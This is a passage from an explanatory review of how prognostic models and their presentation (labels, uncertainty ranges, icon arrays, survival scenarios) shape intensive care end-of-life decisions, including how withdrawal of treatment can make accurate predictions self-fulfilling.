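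The effect also shrinks as the setting becomes more realistic. *Physician Self-assessment of Shared Decision-making in Simulated Intensive Care Unit Family Meetings* describes a later trial in which 116 intensive care doctors each met an actor playing the daughter of an 81-year-old patient with an estimated 88% risk of death. About half the doctors first answered questions about his prognosis. These doctors were more likely than the others to tell the daughter that her father was sick enough to die (68% versus 43%), but only 13% of each group offered care focused entirely on comfort. In PONDER-ICU, a trial in real intensive care units, asking clinicians to record patients' expected function had no detectable effect on care. Showing doctors a functional estimate on a screen might make them franker with families, but there is little evidence that it would change treatment by itself.

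### Labels

A label replaces the estimate with a category or a suggested action, and it carries associations of its own. *Caregivers attitudes for very premature infants* reports a survey of 279 doctors in training and nurses. Of these, 21% said they would resuscitate a struggling baby born at 24 weeks. The survey also described a premature baby with a 50% chance of survival, without giving its age. Half of such survivors would develop within the normal range. For this baby, 51% said they would resuscitate, although babies born at 24 weeks did at least as well as those figures.

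The respondents may not have known how well these babies do, or "24 weeks" may have sounded worse to them than the facts justified. Either way, they inferred a prognosis from the label, and it was too low. Clinicians who see "metastatic", "frail" or "high risk" without a number could make the same mistake.

The name of the alternative matters too. In a simulation described in Medical Xpress' *Doctor's choice of words may influence family's decision to permit CPR* (2013), people decided whether a critically ill relative should receive resuscitation, which had a 10% chance of success. When the doctor called the alternative a "do not resuscitate" order, 60% chose resuscitation, compared with 49% when the doctor called it "allow natural death". An earlier study, *"Allow natural death" versus "do not resuscitate"* (2008), also found that people were more likely to endorse "allow natural death".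 The participants in the simulation only imagined being surrogates, so the 11-point difference is at best a rough guide for clinicians.

Designers of prognostic software more often have to choose between labels such as "high risk of death" and "may benefit from palliative care". The Pennsylvania clinics used gentler wording of this kind for their weekly lists, but nobody there compared different labels. "May benefit" probably makes it easier for clinicians to act, because they don't have to accept that a patient is dying before offering to talk. It also keeps a frightening six-month risk estimate out of later decisions about ventilators or dialysis, which it was never intended to inform.

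The Pennsylvania model's output doesn't support the phrase "may benefit", because the model predicted only death, not who would gain from a conversation. Some patients at low risk of death have symptoms that palliative care could relieve, and a list based on predicted mortality will leave them out. A clinician who sees only the suggestion can't notice this omission or an error in the model's estimate of a patient's risk.

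Clinicians sometimes resist the action a label recommends. In one case that Wood and colleagues described, 91% of respondents put the baby at "extremely high" risk, for which the framework recommends comfort care, but only 58% of all respondents planned it. Of those who planned comfort care, 92% would have given active treatment if the parents asked. Respondents could depart from the recommendation because they had the baby's details and knew what the category meant. A prompt that reads "consider a goals-of-care conversation" could let clinicians do the same if one click showed that "of 100 patients like this, 70 die within six months and 30 live".

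## How should uncertainty be shown?

The statement "Of 100 patients like this, 70 die within six months and 30 live" makes it clear that nobody can say which group a patient will be in. But it doesn't show how reliable the figure of 30 is. The wording would be the same whether a model had learned that figure from thousands of similar patients or extrapolated it from a dozen.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

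A model might estimate that a 68-year-old woman on a ventilator, with pneumonia and failing kidneys, has a 30% chance of leaving hospital alive.

Some of the uncertainty is chance, which data from more patients would not reduce. Even a perfect model with every measurement anyone could take today couldn't predict whether the patient will pick up another infection next week.

The 30% itself may also be uncertain. Suppose she has a rare muscle disease, the developers trained the model at a different hospital that saw few such patients, and one of today's blood results is missing. Developers can gauge part of this uncertainty by refitting the model many times on random samples of its training records and seeing how much her estimate changes. If nine in ten of the refitted models put her chance between 10% and 55%, the screen could show "30%, with a range of 10% to 55%". That range may still be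 too narrow, because every sample comes from the same hospital's records and refitting can't show how patients elsewhere differ.

The remaining uncertainty is about whether her doctors will use dialysis. Suppose half of similar patients had dialysis, and 45% of those survived, compared with 15% of the rest. The model would report 30%, which is wrong for either course of treatment. A range is little use here, because her doctors will make that choice themselves. They need an estimate for each option, though these are hard to get from past records because doctors didn't choose at random which patients to dialyse.

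Uncertainty in the estimate can change what the doctors should do next. Suppose the woman once told her daughter that she would put up with weeks of intensive care for a 20% chance of survival, but not for much less. If the 30% estimate is firm, say 28% to 32%, it meets her threshold and her doctors have no reason to wait for a better one. If the range is 10% to 55%, her chance could plausibly be above or below 20%. Her doctors should then get the missing blood result, call a specialist in the muscle disease, and perhaps agree with the daughter on a time-limited trial of intensive care. By the end of the trial, the estimate may be clearly above or below 20%.

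The range around the 30% estimate matters because doctors can usually learn more, and withdrawing a ventilator normally ends their chance to do so. If the decision had to be made at once and nothing more could be learned, the range would make no difference, provided 30% was a fair average of the possibilities.

### Displays for a probability

The interval itself is the most compact display, but it is easy to misread. "10% to 55%" is a range of probabilities, but a reader could take it for a spread of outcomes among patients, or for limits that the true figure must fall within.

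Members of the public struggle to interpret intervals. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* describes randomized web experiments in which people read the results of a public health trial. A margin of error helped only a minority interpret the statistical uncertainty, and it made readers feel the evidence as a whole was even less certain. A plain-language statement of how sure readers could be worked better than no statement, but most people still got the answer wrong. Clinicians have more practice with intervals but may still misread them.

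An icon array can show a 30% chance as 100 small figures with 30 coloured in. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, such arrays make people less likely to focus on the 30 and overlook the 100. In the randomized survey *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, people preferred an array of 100 human figures to the other graphics and read it correctly most often. Some designers have animated the arrays so that the coloured figures jump around at random, to show that nobody can tell who will be affected. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a review, found no evidence that this helped.

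Icon arrays show chance well, but an ordinary one can't show how uncertain the estimate is. Thirty coloured figures out of 100 look the same whether the range is 28% to 32% or 10% to 55%. A designer could show the wider range by colouring 10 figures fully and 45 faintly, but readers might take the faint figures for patients who partly recovered. It is probably safer to use the array for the central estimate and explain the uncertainty in a sentence beside it, such as "This estimate is uncertain because the model was trained on data from few patients with this muscle disease."

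### Displays for survival time

A survival curve starts at 100% and falls as patients die, so its height at any point gives the share still alive. One curve can therefore show survival at both 30 days and a year, as well as whether deaths come early or late. But a curve drawn as one thin line looks exact. If the model's estimates are uncertain, the curve needs a band around it. Readers then have to distinguish the variation in patients' survival times, shown by the slope, from doubt about the curve itself, shown by the band.

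A quantile dot plot can show a survival prediction as 20 dots along a timeline, each standing for a 5% chance. A daughter who wants to know how likely her father is to be alive for a wedding in six months can count the dots after that date. Fourteen dots would mean a 70% chance.

*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared dot plots with three other displays in an online experiment with 622 people. Participants saw a fantasy sports team's predicted scores with and without a new player. They estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay for one. Their estimates were off by an average of 8.6 percentage points with dot plots, 12.4 with smooth probability curves, 14.0 with animations that showed one possible outcome at a time, and 14.8 with intervals.

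The game has the same structure as deciding whether a burdensome treatment improves someone's chances enough to be worth it. Dot plots did not consistently lead to the best decisions, even though people read the odds from them most accurately. Hospitals that test a display should therefore test clinicians' decisions as well as their understanding.

#### Working out scenarios from a median

Doctors often have only a median survival time, by which half of similar patients will have died. *Disarming the guarded prognosis* warns that if a doctor gives this as "12 months", patients often take it for a limit. It proposed turning the median into a range by simple multiplication.

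The reasoning starts by assuming that a group's risk of death is the same every month, so the number alive halves at regular intervals. If median survival is m months, the share still alive after t months is (1/2)^(t/m). The table compares this formula with the rule of thumb in *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer* (Nahm, Stockler and colleagues, 2022) for a median of 12 months.

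| Multiple of the median | Time | Still alive, by the formula | Still alive, by the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 months | 84% | 90% |
| One half | 6 months | 71% | 75% |
| Double | 24 months | 25% | 25% |
| Three times | 36 months | 12.5% | 10% |

The worst case is less than 3 months, the most likely case 6 to 24 months, and the best case 36 months or more. The ranges extend further above the median than below it because survival time can't be less than zero, while a few people live for years.

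The formula and the rule differ most on early deaths. If the risk of death is constant, 10% of patients die by about a sixth of the median survival time, the multiple that *Disarming the guarded prognosis* originally suggested for the worst case. Researchers later found that a quarter of the median fitted trials of chemotherapy and targeted drugs, probably because people close to death seldom enter trials.

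Nahm and colleagues tested the rule with 33 Australian oncologists and 222 patients who had asked for numbers or accepted them when offered. The oncologist estimated each patient's median survival time, and a web tool calculated the scenarios. Only 27% of the medians were close to the patient's actual survival time. But the proportions of patients who died within each range were close to those expected: 7% within the worst-case range (about 10% expected), 51% within the most likely range (about 50%) and 13% within the best-case range (about 10%).

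Those figures leave out 29% of patients, who died in the gaps between the ranges. If median survival is 12 months, a patient who dies after 4 or 30 months fits none of the three scenarios. Doctors should explain this, or a family might think the scenarios cover every possible outcome.

Of the patients who answered the questionnaire, 91% found the explanation helpful and 41% found it upsetting, which means many found it both. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a single number would have been less helpful or more upsetting.

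The multiples also depend on the shape of the survival curve. *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* (Smith-Uffen, Park and colleagues, 2024) checked them against trials of newer treatments for this skin cancer. A quarter of the median gave an accurate worst case in four of five groups of patients on targeted drugs, but in none of the ten groups on immunotherapy. Patients given a single immunotherapy drug as their first treatment had a median survival of about 36.5 months, so the rule put the worst case at about 9 months, but a tenth of them had died by 4.4 months. Some patients get little from immunotherapy and die early while others live for years, and the long survivors raise the median far above the early survival times. Smith-Uffen and colleagues suggest telling these patients the percentages alive at one, two and five years instead.

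The same problem is likely in intensive care, where many patients die within days but those who recover may live for decades. A model that predicts a whole survival curve doesn't need multiples, because its designers can use the curve to find the times at which 90%, 75%, 25% and 10% of patients are still alive.

### Best and worst cases in intensive care

In Best Case/Worst Case-ICU, a tool for trauma units, clinicians describe the scenarios as stories, without probabilities. Each day on rounds, the team leader names any event that has changed the patient's course and describes the best and worst plausible outcomes of the current treatment. A colleague records these on a chart in or near the room, with a star for the best case. If a stroke rules out independent living, the team moves the star. Staff then use the chart to tell the family what the team hopes for and is worried about.

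Zimmermann, Zelenski and colleagues, in *Best case/worst case for the trauma ICU*, compared 48 patients before the tool's introduction at two trauma centres with 38 after. Families' median rating of communication about the end of life rose from 4.5 to 6.6 out of 10, and nurses' from 4.1 to 6.0. Clinicians' overall moral distress, the strain of giving care they believe is wrong, did not change, though doctors were less troubled by colleagues giving false hope. The two groups of families came from different periods and were not randomized, so something other than the tool could have improved communication.

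*Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units* (Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the tool reached 1,354 of 1,849 eligible patients (73%) at eight American trauma centres that adopted it. The estimate is based on the number of up-to-date charts, but a completed chart did not always mean that anyone had discussed it with the family. Clinicians said that families understood the injuries better and were less shocked when a decision came, because they had heard for days that it might. Fritz and colleagues had no direct reports from families.

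Staff said the chart took one or two minutes per patient, but busy teams still skipped it. After 12 months, seven of the eight centres no longer used it, although clinicians at four of those seven reportedly still talked to families in terms of best and worst cases. Talking this way may be easier to keep up than filling in the chart.

Fritz and colleagues' work was part of a randomized trial that introduced the tool at different centres at different times. UC Davis' *A Randomized Clinical Trial of Scenario Planning for Older Adults* describes a plan to follow about 4,500 patients, survey 1,500 relatives and up to 1,600 clinicians, and measure communication, moral distress and length of stay in intensive care. In May 2026, ClinicalTrials.gov listed the trial as active but no longer recruiting. The trial has no results yet on those outcomes, so the evidence that the tool helps families still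 comes only from a small pilot and clinicians' impressions.

#### Trends

The moving star also shows change over time, which clinicians seem to want from software too. For *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2021), Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues interviewed five clinicians at a children's hospital about a model that predicts cardiac arrest within ten minutes. The clinicians said that a rising risk would always make them check the patient again, however uncertain the score. They also wanted to know where the uncertainty came from, for instance whether a sensor had fallen off.

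A trend in risk estimates can be useful even when the estimates themselves are wrong. If a model always overstates a patient's risk by 15 points because of a chronic condition, a rise of 20 points still suggests that something has changed, though it might only be a higher dose of sedation. If the range around each day's estimate is 45 points wide, a change of five points may well be noise. An uncertain rise is enough reason to examine the patient, since that takes little effort, but it is a poor reason to stop treatment.

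All five clinicians initially preferred a sketch that showed the score and its error. But when they used it to discuss what they would do, they mostly talked about the score alone. With another sketch, which two of them found unintuitive, all five discussed the score and its uncertainty together. A third, which faded the colour where the model's uncertainty was high, reminded them of a broken monitor. Five people are too few to choose a design by, but the mismatch between what they preferred and what they discussed is a reason not to choose displays by asking clinicians which they like.

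### Whether readers use the spread

Showing a range improves judgment only if people give the estimate less weight when the range is wide.

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers, to guess apartment rents before and after seeing a model's prediction. One group saw only the predicted rent. The other four also saw a graph of the model's uncertainty, which was narrow, wide, lopsided or split into two peaks. People who saw the narrow graph made final guesses closest to the predicted rent, as they should have. But people who saw the other graphs also made final guesses at least as close to it as people who saw no graph. This was true even for the two-peaked graph, which showed almost no chance that the predicted rent was right.

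Perhaps a graph makes a model look careful and so more believable, whatever the graph shows. The evidence for this is weak. The five groups' differences in how close people ended up to the model's predictions were only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and their differences in how far people moved were not significant (p = 0.17). The researchers also set the "true" rents equal to the model's predictions, so the experiment can't show whether moving toward the model made anyone less accurate. Harrigan and colleagues' interviews also fit this idea, since showing uncertainty made clinicians trust a given score more without changing what they would do about it.

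Readers in the public health trial had the opposite reaction and became too doubtful when they saw a margin of error. So displayed uncertainty can apparently raise or lower trust, and neither change means that people trust the right estimates. Results are better in simpler tasks. McGrath and colleagues cite a game in which players decided when to salt roads before snow, and error bars around the forecast helped them make more money. They also cite an experiment in which intervals increased trust only when people had little else to think about, which is seldom true of intensive care doctors.

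One reason people neglect the spread may be that the average is much easier to use. Kale and colleagues tested this by adding a line at the mean to each of their displays. When the predictions varied little, the line increased the average error in people's estimates by 0.8 points and moved their decisions about 2 points further from the best choice. When the predictions varied a lot, however, the line slightly improved estimates for two of the four displays. These effects were small, and removing the line would not have stopped people from neglecting the spread. Of the 442 participants who gave a usable account of their method, 62% described judging by the distance between the two sets of predictions and did not mention the spread.

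Prognostic software often gives the average far more prominence than a thin line does, with "30%" in large type and the range in small grey print. Making them the same size would have no drawback. Leaving out the average would be a mistake, because "10% to 55%" alone doesn't show which values are more likely, and the gain from omitting the average in Kale and colleagues' experiment was too small to justify losing that information.

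None of these experiments varied the width of the ranges shown with prognoses and measured whether clinicians relied less on the more uncertain ones. Researchers could test this by showing wide ranges for cases where the model is often wrong and narrow ranges elsewhere, then measuring the weight of advice, which is how far clinicians move their own estimates toward the model's. If the weight were the same for both, the ranges would not be helping clinicians judge when to rely on the model.

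### Conformal prediction

Ranges deserve that attention only if they are accurate. A model can give intervals that are far too narrow, and conformal prediction is a method for correcting this without assuming that the model is any good. For survival time, a simple version works like this:

1. Developers train a model, then set aside 99 patients it has never seen and whose survival times they know.
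2. For each patient, they work out the factor by which the prediction missed. If the model predicted 8 months and the patient lived 4 or 16, the factor is 2.
3. They sort the 99 factors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 4.
4. For a new patient with a prediction of 10 months, they divide and multiply by 4, which gives a range of 2.5 to 40 months.

The new patient's factor is unknown, but if she comes from the same population as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. So there is a 90% chance that it falls in the first 90 places, which would put her survival time inside the range. A bad model's ranges will also contain the survival time 90% of the time, but they will be very wide. In practice, some patients are still alive when a study ends, so developers need a more complicated version of this method.

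The 90% holds across patients as a group. Suppose a hospital gives such ranges to 1,000 people, of whom 900 have common conditions and 100 have liver failure. If the ranges contain the true survival time for 855 of the first group and 45 of the second, they are right for 900 people, or 90% overall. But they are right for only 45% of the patients with liver failure. A doctor would mislead the wife of one of these patients by telling her that his range has a 90% chance of containing his survival time.

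Developers can calibrate the ranges separately for patients with liver failure, and the guarantee then holds for those patients as a group. But the man may also be unusually young or have a rare infection, and each further split leaves fewer patients to calibrate on, so splitting can't produce a guarantee for him individually. The guarantee also stops holding if the hospital's patients or treatments come to differ from those in the calibration set, so staff would need to keep checking how often the ranges are right.

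Conformal prediction gives ranges or sets for outcomes that someone can eventually observe, such as how long a patient lived. Nobody ever observes a patient's true probability of survival, so the method does not ordinarily produce a range for it, such as "10% to 55%". If the question is whether a patient will leave hospital alive, the method gives "survives", "dies", or both. "Both" means that the model cannot rule out either outcome at the chosen confidence level, which may be a reason to give no estimate at all.

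### Do ranges get in the way of decisions?

A doctor could fairly object that she learns nothing new from a range of 10% to 55%. Worse, a surgeon who believes the woman on the ventilator has a 50% chance of surviving and an intensive care doctor who believes she has a 15% chance can both cite the range as support. A single estimate of 30% would at least have given them both a reason to reconsider.

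When trauma centres first used the scenario tool Best Case/Worst Case-ICU, some clinicians said that the best case was for the family to choose comfort care. They gave their own view of what should happen instead of the most favorable plausible result of treatment. Trainers corrected them, but software that displayed a "best case" without training its users could not correct this mistake.

The objection is weaker against the range itself. If the model cannot distinguish a 15% chance of survival from a 50% chance for this patient, showing only "30%" would end the doctors' disagreement by hiding how little information the model provides. The doctors would do better to ask why they disagree, since the surgeon may know something about the muscle disease or may only be hopeful.

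In Nahm and colleagues' trial, 88% of the patients said the three scenarios helped them make plans, and 71% of the health professionals said the scenarios would help with decisions about treatment. But the trial did not record whether anyone decided sooner or better, so it cannot show whether uncertainty paralyzes people. The patients were also outpatients with months to think. In intensive care, putting off a decision usually means the ventilator stays on, which is itself a choice and may be one the patient would have refused.

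A wide range should therefore come with a plan for narrowing it. For the woman with pneumonia, the team might write that the missing blood result is due this afternoon, that they expect her to need less oxygen by Friday if she is recovering, and that they will meet her daughter on Friday whatever has happened. If the range is still wide by then, the doctors will have to decide with her daughter on the best estimate they have, as they would have without the software.

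## Can an accurate estimate bring about the death it predicts?

If the doctors and the daughter stop treatment because the woman's estimate is low, she will die, and the hospital's records will show one more patient who had a low estimate and died. Nobody will find out whether she would have lived with continued treatment. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because people act on it, and an accurate prediction can become one as easily as a wrong one.

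### How the prediction comes true

Suppose 100 patients are unconscious after cardiac arrest, and 10 of them would survive with full treatment. A model correctly gives each of them a 10% chance. Their doctors think a 10% chance is too low to justify continuing, so they withdraw life-sustaining treatment from all 100 patients, and all of them die. The death rate among patients with this estimate has risen from 90% with full treatment to 100%, so anyone who checks how often death follows a low estimate will conclude that the model has become more reliable.

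The model also appears to rank patients better. Suppose the hospital has another 100 patients with a 60% chance of survival, whose doctors keep treating them, and 60 survive. When all 200 patients got full treatment, the AUROC was 0.77, partly because ten survivors had the lower estimate. With no change to the model, those ten patients' deaths alone raise the AUROC to 0.86, because every remaining survivor has the higher estimate.

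Retraining the model on the new records makes the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. Her hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so she and others like her go without it and die. After developers retrain the model on these deaths, its estimate for the next such patient is 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the records can't show that because no one like her received the treatment.

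The same thing can happen before a hospital installs any software. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that most deaths among patients who stay unconscious in intensive care after cardiac arrest follow a decision to withdraw treatment. A model trained on such records partly learns what doctors decided. If doctors at one hospital always stopped treating patients over 80 who were still unconscious on the third day, the records would show no survivors among them. The model would then put such patients' chance of survival near zero, whatever their real chance with continued treatment.

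Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* that each death after withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment seems to confirm the poor prognosis, so a doctor can practise for years without discovering that she is too pessimistic.

Some software predicts doctors' decisions openly. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows what percentage of intensive care doctors would continue treatment, try it for a week or withdraw it. A mortality model's estimate also partly reflects doctors' decisions if the model was trained on data that includes withdrawals, but clinicians see the estimate as a fact about the patient.

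Withdrawing treatment at a 10% chance of survival can be a reasonable choice. Some of the 100 patients would have refused weeks of intensive care for those odds, and Elmer and colleagues accept that surrogates can properly choose withdrawal when recovery is still possible. But the deaths that follow aren't evidence of what treatment would have achieved.

### When a harmful model still looks good

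Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out mathematically when an accurate prediction can bring about the outcome it predicts in a simple setting. A model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as survival. Before using the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one. With it, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a cutoff, so they treat one of the two groups and not the other. The mix of patients stays the same.

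Under one definition, a model is self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if a group of patients does worse than under the old policy. Suppose the outcome is survival, and doctors who used to treat everyone now treat only the group with the better prediction. That group's survival doesn't change. If treatment was helping the other group, fewer of its members now survive, and the gap between the groups widens. This harm raises the model's AUROC, because the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

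In their example, a hospital restricts radiotherapy for end-stage cancer to the patients expected to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital denies treatment to the patients it would have helped.

The proof does not depend on the model's initial accuracy, so a high AUROC on past records, even from other hospitals, does not guarantee that using the model will help patients. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

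A falling AUROC can be good news. In the trial of electrocardiogram warnings, doctors responded to a high predicted risk of death by treating more. When that works, patients whom the model ranked as likely to die survive, and the model looks less accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe such a model as a victim of its own success. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' setting, the meaning of a change in AUROC depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

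| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with good predicted survival | Harmful | Beneficial |
| No one | Only patients with good predicted survival | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Only patients at high predicted risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| No one | Only patients at high predicted risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

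#### Calibration before and after

Calibration gives a better warning in the example of the 100 patients, because the model's 10% estimate no longer matches the survival rate, which is now zero. But van Amsterdam and colleagues show that good calibration doesn't mean a model is useful either.

If a model is calibrated on past records and stays calibrated after doctors start using it, its estimate for each group equals that group's survival rate under both the old and the new treatment policy. The two survival rates must therefore be the same. Either doctors treat the group as before, or they have changed its treatment without affecting survival.

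Van Amsterdam and colleagues' conclusion that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions goes too far for end-of-life care, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If doctors stop ventilating patients who would have died anyway, survival stays the same and the model stays calibrated, but those patients may avoid days of burdensome treatment.

The setting is also much simpler than an intensive care unit, where doctors already withdraw treatment from some patients and don't apply a cutoff mechanically. In MARS-ED, doctors hardly changed anything after seeing a score. A real model also gives the same estimate to many kinds of patients, so harm to some could cancel out benefit to others and leave calibration intact. The mathematics proves that a model can harm patients and still look accurate, but it doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals.

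### What hospitals should monitor

A hospital that tracks only accuracy could keep a harmful model or abandon a helpful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, and they recommend tracking treatment decisions and patient outcomes instead. In the example, the hospital would see withdrawals among patients with the 10% estimate rise from none to 100 and survivors fall from ten to none. That change calls for an investigation even if the AUROC is high.

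When estimates are very low, survival figures are weak evidence of whether stopping treatment caused deaths. If 100 patients each have a 10% chance of surviving with full treatment, the probability that all of them die despite receiving it is about 1 in 38,000. If each has a 1% chance, that probability is 37%. So a hospital is least able to detect preventable deaths among the patients whose treatment doctors are most likely to stop. It would do better to review decisions to withdraw treatment, including how soon they follow the estimate and what other evidence the doctors had.

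Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction can mislead, because other things change too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster-randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose which clinicians or units see the estimates, then compare outcomes for all their patients. Balcarcel and colleagues also favor such trials but warn that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

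### Evidence from cardiac arrest

To estimate how many patients die because of a pessimistic prognosis, researchers have looked most closely at cardiac arrest, where they can compare places with different customs.

#### Places where doctors rarely withdraw treatment

Doctors in South Korea and parts of Italy seldom withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Lagebrant and colleagues used this difference in a study of 1,717 patients. In two large trials that permitted withdrawal, doctors had stopped treatment for 497 of these patients because they expected a poor neurological outcome, at a median of 143 hours (about six days) after cardiac arrest. The other 1,220 came from Korean and Italian studies with little or no withdrawal.

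For each patient, the researchers calculated a propensity score, the probability that doctors would withdraw treatment from someone with those characteristics. They paired patients from the two trials with Korean or Italian patients who had similar scores and the same number of unfavourable signs, such as certain findings on a brain scan. Under European guidelines from 2021, two or more of these signs predict a poor outcome, and the prognosis is indeterminate with fewer than two.

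A good outcome meant being independent in basic daily activities six months later.

| Matched pairs | Good outcome after withdrawal | Good outcome in comparison patients | Comparison patients who survived with a poor outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs, Korea | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 | 20 (15%) |
| Two or more signs, Italy | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 | 17 (25%) |
| Any number of signs, Korea | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 (18%) | 41 (14%) |
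| Any number of signs, Italy | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) | 37 (22%) |

None of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with two or more signs had a good outcome, whether or not they were matched, so the true rate of good outcomes is unlikely to be much above 1%. Yet between 15% and 25% of the matched comparison patients survived with severe disability, while everyone in the withdrawal group died. Doctors' decisions about treatment therefore didn't affect the accuracy of predicting that these patients would not recover well, but a prediction that they would all die came true partly because doctors stopped treatment.

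The finding for indeterminate prognoses is more troubling. The study's counts imply that about 37% of comparison patients with an indeterminate prognosis in Korea (55 of 148) and 46% in Italy (43 of 94) had a good outcome. The abstract reports 18–26% for this group, but those percentages are for all matched patients, including those with two or more signs, none of whom had a good outcome.

Those figures may exaggerate how many good recoveries withdrawal prevented. The matching variables did not include how long patients stayed unconscious. Someone whose doctors stopped treatment on the sixth day had already gone six days without waking, while some comparison patients may have woken sooner. The researchers found matches for only 60% of the withdrawal group in Korea and 33% in Italy. Doctors may also have seen signs of a poor outcome that are missing from the data. Patients from the two trials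 may have received different care than the other patients did.

Another comparison in the same study seems to show that withdrawing treatment didn't reduce the number of good outcomes, but it doesn't rule out a substantial loss. Lagebrant and colleagues matched all eligible patients, whether or not doctors had withdrawn treatment, and found that 31–32% had a good outcome both where withdrawal was allowed and where it was rare. They also estimated that about 88 patients in the withdrawal group would have done well with continued treatment. That is 18% of the group but only 3% of the 2,768 eligible patients in the two trials, and better care in other respects could hide a difference that small.

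#### What experts thought of the patients who died

Elmer and colleagues instead asked experts to judge individual cases. They studied 2,391 patients who arrived unconscious at one American hospital between 2010 and 2022. For 1,431 of them, nobody could know what full treatment would have achieved. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them in this group because doctors may have held back some treatments without recording it.

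At least three of 38 international experts reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. The reviewers all put the chance below 1% in 36% of cases and at 1% or more in 16%. In the remaining 48%, they disagreed about whether it was below 1%.

The study found that 64% of these patients had some chance of recovery, but it counted a patient if even one expert gave a chance of 1%. With a threshold of 10%, the share falls to 14% (203 patients), and the experts all agreed on only 18 of those. This suggests that most of these patients had little chance of recovery, that a minority had a real one, and that experts often can't agree on who belonged to that minority.

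No one can check these judgments against outcomes. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawal is common. Experts at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than the others. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts, whose median estimate for these patients was above 50%. This shows that the experts can recognize clear recoveries, but not whether they can tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance.

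The timing of withdrawal is also a concern. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review of severe brain injury, notes that the Neurocritical Care Society advises waiting at least 72 hours. At Elmer and colleagues' hospital, half of the withdrawals for an expected poor neurological outcome happened within 76 hours. A quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

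### How these deaths enter a model

How developers count patients whose doctors stopped treatment can matter more than anything else about the model. In Elmer and colleagues' data, 620 patients recovered, 340 had a known poor outcome and 1,431 had an uncertain one. The recovery rate is 26% if developers count the uncertain cases as poor outcomes, 65% if they leave them out, and 86% if they count them as recoveries. Counting them as poor outcomes builds doctors' past pessimism into the model, while leaving them out makes its estimates of recovery too high, because doctors tended to continue treatment for the patients with the best prospects.

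Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, used patients and expert judgments from the same research to train ten models that differed only in how they handled withdrawals of treatment. The models performed almost equally well on patients with known outcomes, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.93. But for 323 (19.6%) of the 1,650 patients whose outcomes were unknown because doctors had withdrawn treatment, one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less and another put it above 10%. The estimates for one patient ranged from under 5% to over 70%.

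The model that assumed every withdrawal was correct gave 52% of these patients a chance of 1% or less. The model that ignored withdrawals gave 30% of them a chance that low, and the model that used the most optimistic expert's judgment gave 0.6% of them a chance that low. A doctor would see only one of these models and couldn't tell that another, which scored equally well on the usual test, gave a very different estimate.

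Training a model to agree with experts does not solve the problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with almost identical AUROCs on patients with known outcomes (0.882 and 0.884). For patients with unknown outcomes, the first model's estimates differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points, and the second's by only 5. However, the second model gave low estimates to nearly everyone, including much lower chances than the first gave to patients who had in fact recovered.

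*Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a 2026 article, suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes influenced by earlier decisions. That would weaken the self-fulfilling prophecy, but it would also make the model's estimates more optimistic, as leaving out the affected patients does.

### Estimates that assume continued treatment

The daughter of the woman on the ventilator needs to know her mother's chance of surviving if treatment continues. An ordinary model instead estimates how often similar patients survived under whatever care they received.

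Suppose that doctors withdrew treatment from 60 of 100 similar patients, who all died, and continued it for 40, of whom 16 survived. The ordinary estimate is 16%. Let q be the share of the 60 who would have survived with continued treatment. The chance of survival if doctors had continued treatment for everyone is then:

16% + (60% × q)

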